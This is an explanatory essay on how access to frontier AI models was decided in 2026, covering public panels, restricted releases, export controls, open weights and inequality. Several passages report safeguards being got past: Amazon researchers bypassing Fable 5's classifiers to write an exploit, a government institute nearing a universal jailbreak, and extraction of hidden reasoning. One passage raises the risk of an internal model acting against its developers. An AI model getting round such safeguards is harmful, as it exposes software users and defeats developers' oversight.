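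Anthropic never promised to use the public's constitution in its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, which its staff wrote with advice from outside experts.

In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out methods of consulting the public through its program Democratic Inputs to AI. The teams tried approaches such as online deliberation and collections of difficult cases, each with its own participants, so the program produced no single verdict. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments were not meant to be binding, at least for the time being. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge possible answers from its models, then compared their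 judgments with its Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave. OpenAI changed some passages where people disagreed with the document and left others as they were.

| Process | Participants | How organizers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | To match the adult population | A constitution for a test model |
| Taiwan's assembly on online fraud, 2024 | 447 people | Random text messages, then a sample to match the population | Proposals that resembled a later law |
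| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in various countries | Online recruitment | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | About 1,000 people a round, from dozens of countries | Online recruitment | Published opinions |
| Stanford's forum on AI agents, 2025 | About 500 people in the United States and India | Samples meant to represent the public | Advice to technology companies |

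The Collective Intelligence Project runs the Global Dialogues to find out what people around the world want from AI. Participants give opinions without having to agree on a rule. At a Stanford University forum supported by several technology companies, participants discussed AI agents in small groups and questioned experts. They were more willing to trust agents with routine tasks than with medical or financial decisions, and wanted people to approve important actions. Neither process bound anyone, so the companies could adopt the forum's advice or ignore it.

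Even when organizers choose a panel's participants fairly, they have a lot of control over it, since they set the agenda and decide what to do with the answers. A company may be willing to ask how its chatbot should discuss politics, for example, but never ask whether it should train a more powerful model.

### Who gets to write the rules

In campaigns over data centers, residents have written rules that officials have to follow. These campaigns are partly an exception to what skeptics say, which is that groups without great wealth can delay or veto a project but seldom write the rules. In Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and other residents helped more than a dozen communities draft ballot measures, WVXU reports. Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, collected signatures for a measure that requires voters to approve special tax districts above $10 million, which developers can use for data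 centers. It passed with 66 percent of the vote in April, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

But the rules cover land, electricity and local taxes. An Ohio town can keep out a large data center, but it has no say over how a company tests a model it trains elsewhere. Scarcer computing power might slow the whole industry, though Lichtenberg reports that in May Moody's, a credit rating agency, considered chip shortages a more pressing limit than local opposition.

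The skeptics are closer to the truth about rules for the models themselves. The signers of the July letter left others to design the tools, while Amodei, a chief executive, proposed detailed legislation in November. Panels have written principles for AI, but only the companies could decide whether to use them.

Taiwan's assembly got further because the government had chosen a problem on which it already wanted to legislate. In March 2024, the assembly's members proposed that online platforms should verify who pays for advertisements and be liable for losses from fraudulent ones. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar requirements. The assembly probably influenced the details of the law more than the decision to legislate.

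Workers can also win binding rules on AI if they can stop production. Hollywood's screenwriters, most of them far from rich, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, studios cannot require them to use AI and cannot treat its output as a writer's work. The studios accepted these terms because they needed scripts, whereas members of public panels have nothing comparable to withhold.

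Ohio residents may get to vote on a constitutional amendment that would ban data centers using more than 25 megawatts anywhere in the state. The group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures and hopes to put the amendment on the 2027 ballot. More than 200 data center projects are planned or under construction in Ohio. Developers turned away by one town can currently look for another, but the amendment would prevent them from building data centers above the limit in any Ohio town.

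## Who was allowed to use the strongest models in 2026

AI companies and the US government decided who could use the strongest models of 2026, sometimes one customer at a time. Voters had no say in this, although they can keep a data center out of their town. Restricted release means giving only chosen users access to a model or its full abilities, either at first or permanently. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, but companies later usually opened new models to anyone who would pay, and often offered free access too.

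### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for repairing important software before attackers get similar tools. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

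On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners because a successful attack on any one's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements.

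The criterion makes sense because one repair by Apple or Microsoft protects millions of people. But only Anthropic judged who met it, and a county hospital or a two-person software firm had little chance of qualifying. In the same announcement, the company predicted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. By then it had chosen about 200 organizations, at most one for every thousand it expected to need them.

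### One model in two forms

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards, which Anthropic described in its launch announcement.

Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check each request to Fable 5 for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is notified. Mythos 5 doesn't have the hacking classifiers. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biologists, which would keep the hacking classifiers but remove those for biology and chemistry.

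Two people can pay the same price for Fable 5 and get quite different capabilities. A novelist in effect gets the full model, while a freelance security tester gets Opus 4.8 for much of her work. So does a biologist, because at launch the classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the best model in the world for cybersecurity, but Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks in the company's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the classifiers.

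Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for some users. If one session in 25 belonged to a biologist or a security worker, and the classifiers intervened in all of those sessions and no others, the average would be only 4 percent.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Honest users without approval may therefore have harmless requests blocked. Some approved users also get more privacy. Anthropic normally keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for misuse, but according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some vetted security customers could keep existing agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their traffic.

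Without the classifiers, Anthropic would probably have withheld the whole model from the public, as it had with Mythos Preview. The classifiers therefore helped users such as novelists, even if they did little for biologists.

### The June export restrictions

The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on the evening of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Export rules can apply to foreigners inside the country because letting them use controlled technology there may count as a "deemed export", as the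 law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies.

The directive barred only foreigners from the two models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both for everyone, including Americans. Glasswing's members could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, because the directive did not cover Anthropic's other models.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had used it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic wanted its product back, so it had a reason to understate the problem. But it also reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards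 and Innovation considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 the government sent a letter allowing Anthropic to give it to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that these institutions were described as "trusted", but that word hardly provides a criterion for choosing them. Glasswing's foreign partners and some of its American ones had to keep waiting. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Even then, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

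By that time Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company had promised government testers earlier access to important new models, along with staff to help them and computing power for their research. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

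Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear, public standards. The complaint is reasonable, since the directive gave no details of the security concern and customers had no warning. Officials could fairly reply that a company should not be the only judge of whether its safeguards have failed.

### A voluntary delay for GPT-5.6

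OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 organizations access to the model on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer.

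*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that OpenAI did not name the organizations and described them only as trusted partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including security workers and partners abroad. After more government testing, OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*.

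Formally, OpenAI did not need permission. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order Trump signed on June 2 directed agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies could show the government new models up to 30 days before a wider release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaims any authority to require licenses. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted."

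Yet Lutnick had written about approving Fable 5 only a week earlier. OpenAI had also accepted the limit while the government was keeping the best models of Anthropic, its main rival, off the market. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department act against a competitor. Fear of similar treatment can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic.

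Other companies cannot easily tell when to expect a similar request. Under the June 2 order, agencies use classified tests of hacking ability to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.

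All this is close to what a follower of Mills would expect, including the sharp disagreements between executives and officials.

### Mythos 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for a small set of vetted organizations. It does not describe the group as exclusively American, but for the first time its pre-release testing did not include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given access to similar bodies in the US. Anthropic had not explained the decision, and British officials worried that US companies were becoming protectionist. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

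Others besides Britain may have lost out. When the institute tested Fable 5 in June, it quickly made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic's public bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Leaving out such a capable tester makes it more likely that someone with worse intentions will find the next weakness first.

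Google became more open during the year about how it chose who got access. In July it reserved a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners without publishing how it would select them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. In September it started the Fairwind Program, with more than 650 partners around the world. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the program's priorities as governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software.

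Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out further conditions. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record, only the applicant's own security staff may use the models, and nobody may resell access. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so an organization that isn't a Google Cloud customer apparently has to become one first.

At the end of September, Google gave its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to Fairwind partners before anyone else. Their version lacked the usual limits on hacking, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a wider release on October 13 to developers, businesses and consumers. Consumers needed a paid plan, which started at $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4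 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. People on the free plan still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

| Release or restriction | Who chose the users | Published criterion | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Critical software, where an attack could be catastrophic | The public and most security teams |
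| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Commerce Department | US nationality | Foreigners under the order, everyone in practice |
| Mythos 5, June 26 | US government and Anthropic | "Trusted" US organizations | Foreign partners and some American ones |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI and the US government | "Trusted partners" | Everyone else until July 9 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic | Vetting | The public, and the UK institute before release |
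| Gemini 4 Argon, late September | Google | Important defenders who pass background checks | Everyone else until October 13, and free users after that |

### Time to repair software

If everyone gets a strong model on the same day, an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired software flaw, while defenders have to find and repair as many as they can. Releasing the model to defenders first gives them time to do this, which Flynn calls an "adaptation window". Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Google says that the security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software that hospitals use worldwide, and that the flaw exposed sensitive personal information.

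Finding flaws makes nobody safer until someone repairs them. Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Organizations then have to install the patches, and attackers can study a published patch to learn which flaw it repaired. Defenders had two weeks with Argon, which may be enough for a large cloud company to protect its own systems but is very short for a hospital with a small IT department.

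The window also closes when attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Later that month, a source told Axios that GPT-5.6 already had "Mythos-like" capability. The case for restriction therefore holds only for a limited time, and it is stronger for hacking and dangerous biology than for a model's other abilities.

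### Favored firms, excluded allies and unchecked claims

Companies with early access can use it to get ahead of competitors as well as attackers. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing, so smaller rivals had to compete against firms with a better tool. Being selected was worth money from the first day, though the advantage may not last.

Restriction can also protect the developer. The Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, the public form of Mythos 5.1, has safeguards covering AI research and development as well as biology and hacking. These may keep people from automating AI research recklessly, and may also keep competitors from using Anthropic's best model to build their own models.

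Excluding allies is hard to defend on security grounds, because many countries rely on the same software. A flaw that a Dutch water company could have found in its control system may also be in an American one. The companies seem to accept this argument, since Glasswing and Fairwind both have foreign partners. The broadest exclusion of allies was the Commerce Department's June order, which applied equally to a British hospital's security team and a hostile spy.

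Xataka mainly objects that outsiders cannot examine a model they cannot use, or the criteria companies use to decide who gets access. Google, for example, did not name the hospital software in which Wiz found a flaw or say whether anyone had patched it. Withholding these details may protect hospitals, but it also prevents readers from checking one of Google's best arguments.

The September accord between Trump and AI executives partly addresses this objection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that outside auditors would check each company's controls. But the auditors would report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public would have little to examine.

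Most of these problems come from how companies and officials restrict access. They could fix several without helping attackers by publishing their criteria, explaining refusals and letting an allied government's testers examine a model before release. Google's conditions for Fairwind are a first step. The advantage to favored firms is harder to remove, since early access for some firms gives them a head start over the rest.

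### Models that stay inside the company

A developer always has access to its own restricted models, without having to be selected. Google gave its own teams the version of Argon without limits on hacking. It also used Argon to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across its data centers and to rewrite large amounts of its code.

A company can also keep a model entirely to itself. In the autumn OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference because the model had failed safety tests, but kept it as a line of research, according to Xataka.

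In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but warned that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

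Restricting a model to internal use prevents some harms, because criminals can't ask it for help and competitors can't train on its answers. But it doesn't reduce the danger that the model will act against its developers' wishes, and it may make that danger harder for outsiders to notice. It would also leave one company with abilities that its customers, its competitors and most governments lack. Other people would benefit only from what the company chose to make with the model, such as a new drug or better software.

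Testing under the June 2 order is voluntary and takes place before a wider release, so a company that never plans a wider release might never show its model to the government. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Amodei's proposed federal law would also cover internal use.

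### Open weights

People without approval can instead download a capable open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models were about three months behind the best models on average, and in late 2026 the gap is still some months.

The public got GPT-5.6 and Argon about two weeks after the first chosen users, so for ordinary work a paid subscription is usually a quicker way to get the newest abilities than waiting for an open-weight model. But a security worker whom Anthropic has not approved may wait much longer for the abilities that Fable withholds, and she might get them sooner from an open-weight model that catches up with Mythos.

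It is difficult to tell how close the open models are to that point. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding, and wrote the same code to exploit one of them. But much weaker Anthropic models could write that code too, so the result shows only that Amazon's examples were easy.

Open weights give users freedoms that even Anthropic's approved customers lack. They can run the model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, and nobody checks their nationality. They can also keep using it if the developer or a government later decides to withdraw access, whereas Fable's users lost access in one evening. Independent researchers can test the model without asking permission, which answers part of Xataka's objection.

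Users without their own servers can rent them from a hosting company, but then they depend on that company. Flynn, whose employer sells an alternative, argues that smaller open-weight models may do poorly on complicated repairs and leave security teams to build their own tools.

Attackers can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and its developer can't monitor what they do or recall the model. Anthropic's main argument for Glasswing was that defenders should prepare for when such models can do what Mythos does.

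Restrictions on closed models may also slow the open ones. Anthropic uses classifiers to block distillation because it fears that foreign companies will copy Fable's abilities and release them without safeguards. In the autumn, OpenAI stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It attributed the campaign partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi. Nobody outside these companies knows how much open-weight developers depend on such copying. If they depend on it heavily, keeping the best models internal would slow them too, because they would have no outputs from those models to copy.

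## Whether early access becomes lasting advantage

A two-week wait for a model such as GPT-5.6 or Gemini 4 Argon does little harm by itself. It would matter much more if the people who get strong AI first could use it to stay ahead. The argument that they can goes roughly like this:

1. Some people and organizations have better AI agents than others, or have more of them, or have them sooner.
2. These agents bring their users income and influence that people without them cannot match.
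3. The users can turn their gains into a larger or more durable lead, by speeding up their own progress or by holding others back.
4. AI replaces so much human labor that workers and citizens lose the bargaining power they might have used to demand a share.
5. A few people with exclusive access to the best AI can use it to take political power, after which nobody can make them share.

If the claims about agents and growing leads are true, economic inequality could last a long time. The claims about bargaining power and political power explain why governments might fail to correct it.

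### Better agents and more of them

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, such as finding a supplier and negotiating a price. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the availability of agents (whether someone has one), their quality (how capable, fast and reliable they are, and which tools they can use) and their quantity (how many someone can run at once). These differences compound, so a company with many excellent agents has a much bigger advantage over a person with one poor agent than quality or quantity alone would give it.

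Unlike earlier tools, agents act for their users and compete directly with other people's agents. A spreadsheet helps someone prepare for a negotiation, but an agent can conduct it. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which stronger agents consistently got better deals from weaker ones. If a property company's agents negotiate with every tenant in a city, a tenant with a weak agent may pay more rent. But if she never had time to compare rents herself, she may pay less than before.

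On many tasks, each extra agent adds less benefit than the one before. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try. Ten tries give a 65 percent chance of success and fifty give 99.5 percent, so someone who can afford 5,000 tries has almost no advantage over someone who can afford fifty. A modest allowance of cheap agents would therefore give people most of the benefit on such tasks. It would help them less in contests such as lawsuits and auctions, where an opponent can keep outspending them.

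### When a lead grows

Suppose every company's AI doubles in capability every six months, and one company is six months ahead. Its AI is twice as capable as its rivals' and stays twice as capable for as long as everyone keeps the same pace. If the leader doubles every five months instead, the ratio between its capability and its rivals' after t months is

2 × 2^(t/5 − t/6) = 2 × 2^(t/30)

which reaches 4 after 30 months. The table shows this case and three others.

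| Leader doubles every | Rivals double every | Ratio after 30 months | Rivals' delay after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 | 6 months |
| 5 months | 6 months | 4 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7.5 months | 4 | 15 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 1 | None |

The ratio therefore grows only if the lead speeds up the leader's progress or lets the leader hold rivals back. If rivals progress faster, perhaps because copying is easier than inventing, they catch up.

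A lead that never grows can still bring a lasting advantage if the leader uses it to get something that lasts longer, such as land, a favorable law or a patent. A drug company with a six-month lead in AI could patent the best compounds and keep exclusive rights to them for years after its rivals had equally good AI.

The model also represents capability as a single number, which can exaggerate the value of a lead. If that number is the computing power used in training, performance rises much more slowly than the number. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls with roughly the 0.05th power of the computing power used to train it, so twice as much reduces the error by about 3 percent and four times as much by about 7 percent. A company with four times the computing power does not have an AI four times as useful, although a small reduction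 in error can bring important new abilities.

### Evidence on speeding up and holding back

The leader has to progress 20 percent faster than its rivals to double every five months instead of six. Early measurements of AI's help with AI research fell well short of that. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests algorithms, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. In a randomized trial that year by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Those results are now old, and METR concluded in February 2026 that newer tools probably did speed programmers up. Google has since used Argon on its own code.

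Rivals use AI in their research too, so the leader benefits only from the difference between its models and theirs. The difference could become large if a company kept its best model for its own researchers. Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model helps build its successor. His reason was safety, but the wait would also give rivals some time to catch up.

There is plenty of evidence that leaders try to hold others back. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and Anthropic uses classifiers to try to stop competitors from training on Fable's answers. Sharp and colleagues warn that companies may also sell weaker "export versions" of their agents abroad.

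These efforts have not widened the public gap. If the leaders had been doubling every five months and the followers every six, a six-month delay would have become a year within 30 months. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. They are now only months behind. The followers have therefore progressed at least as fast as the leaders over these two years, but this comparison leaves out unreleased models.

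### Rivals and falling prices

Economists and lawyers had expected a few companies to dominate AI. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but answering a question costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per answer. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, described parts of the AI supply chain as already controlled by one company or a few.

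In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that matching the best model is cheap for anyone willing to wait about six months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, though Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years.

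They also doubt that popularity protects the leader. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, and an AI company could once hope for a similar benefit from training on its users' conversations. Companies now improve their models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, so having many users matters less.

This is a good reply to the fear that one company will keep the best AI for itself indefinitely. It is less reassuring about the markets for chips and cloud computing, which Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out.

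Competition between AI companies also does little to protect workers, because it lowers the price of AI and gives employers a stronger reason to replace them. In one future that Goldstein and Salib describe, AI companies earn thin profit margins and reduce wealth inequality but are still immensely powerful.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of each country's people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft (2026), those for early 2026 from Microsoft's May report, and the latest from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "Global North" here means richer countries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

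| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in use between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft emphasizes, but the ratio has barely changed because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups. This resembles the case in which everyone doubles at the same pace and the leader's proportional advantage stays constant. At its recent pace, the South would need more than two years to reach the level the North had in early 2025.

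*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the estimates rely on anonymized data from Microsoft's own products, which the company adjusts for differences in access to devices. According to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, someone who visits an AI tool once during the period counts the same as a daily user. The measure therefore shows roughly who has access to AI, but not how good their AI is or how much they use it. The change from half-years to quarters also makes the 2025 and 2026 figures less comparable, since more occasional users will appear in six months than in three.

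The differences between countries are larger in Anthropic's data on Claude use. In the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic reported that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, while India's figure was 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic also found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person had about 0.7 percent more use. If that relationship held over larger differences, a country twice as rich would use Claude about 60 percent more.

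In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found that AI use remained uneven between countries but was becoming more even among US states. The Financial Times reported the findings as a warning that rich countries' greater use could deepen inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objects that the research does not really support this. The objection is fair, because data on who uses AI don't measure what users gain from it. Rich countries would use AI more even if it brought them no extra income, since they have better internet connections and more office work.

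OpenAI's figures look more encouraging for poor countries, though the gap in use could still be widening. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study the company published in September 2025, found especially fast growth in low- and middle-income countries, and OpenAI said that adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. If use rises from 1 to 3 percent in a poor country and from 20 to 30 percent in a rich one, it grows four times as fast in the poor country, but the gap widens from 19 to 27 percentage points.

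According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection, so they could not use it even if it were free. The report also found low use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for training AI, even after accounting for income and internet access.

Education makes a similar difference within rich countries. In a Pew survey in early 2025, about half of American adults with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those with a high school education or less. People with better jobs may also use AI for more valuable work. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reported that higher-skilled workers benefited more than beginners, perhaps because they could fill in gaps in Claude's knowledge.

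### Trials of giving people AI

In 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya to measure what they gained from AI. Half, chosen at random, got a business adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, while the others got a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no difference on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved their results by about 15 percent, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

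The weaker owners had asked for advice about harder problems, so the result may reflect their circumstances more than their ability to use AI. GPT-4 was also much less capable than today's models. Still, the trial is a warning that equal access can increase inequality.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria, published in 2025 as *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, had better results. For six weeks, secondary-school students used a GPT-4 chatbot in after-school English sessions, with guidance from teachers. They scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students outside the program, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Students at every level gained, but girls and students who already had good marks gained most. The trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra lessons, because the comparison group had no after-school sessions.

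Several studies inside companies found the opposite pattern. Sharp and colleagues cite four in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff. In the best known, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer-support workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour with an AI assistant, and the less skilled and less experienced workers improved most. The assistant had learned from conversations by the company's best workers, so it could pass some of their methods on to beginners. (The company introduced it in stages and did not choose at random who got it first.)

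These studies cover only people who already have a job. Other research that Sharp and colleagues cite found less hiring for junior roles in occupations exposed to AI, and a beginner who never gets hired cannot benefit from an AI assistant at work. It is also unclear whether beginners will keep their gains when agents can do the whole job without them.

Two trials from 2026 suggest that knowing how to use AI is becoming as important as having it. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim and colleagues worked with 515 startups and showed a randomly chosen group how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. That group found more uses for AI and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue as the other startups, although all of them could buy the same tools. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn a new software library. Those who could use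 an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a test afterward, and the others scored 67 percent. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

In some trials beginners gained most, and in others people who were already doing well gained most. AI seems to help beginners most when it gives them a tested answer to a routine problem. It helps skilled people more when users have to choose what to ask and judge the advice, as the business owners in Kenya did. None of the trials followed people long enough to show whether an early gain lasts.

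### Slow adoption

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. Electricity is a common example. American factories began installing electric motors in the late 19th century, but their productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings and work to suit the motors.

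A trial at 66 companies, published in 2025, fits this view. About 7,000 office workers took part, and a randomly chosen half received an AI tool for email, documents and meetings. Those who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week, but the trial found no change in the tasks they did, so giving the tool to individual workers did not reorganize the company.

If adoption is slow, getting a model two weeks or even six months early should not bring a company much lasting benefit, because it will still be working out how to use the model when its rivals get it. But companies that reorganize years before their rivals could keep an advantage even after prices fall, because a competitor that can buy the same model right away may still need years to learn what the early adopters learned.

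Slow adoption is also a weaker reason to dismiss fears about the AI companies themselves, because they have fewer customers to persuade and fewer habits to change when they use their own models for research.

### What workers and citizens can withhold

Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 because the studios needed their scripts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that much of ordinary people's influence rests on this kind of need. People influence the economy and the state through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But companies and governments also have to take some care of people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Workers' pay has accounted for about 60 percent of the US economy for more than a century.

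Suppose a strike costs a company $10 million a week. If AI can do 90 percent of the strikers' work, the same strike costs only $1 million a week, and the union has to settle for much less. The threat to quit weakens for the same reason. But while AI still cannot do some essential part of a job, the people who do that part may become more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything, so rising wages would not prove them wrong.

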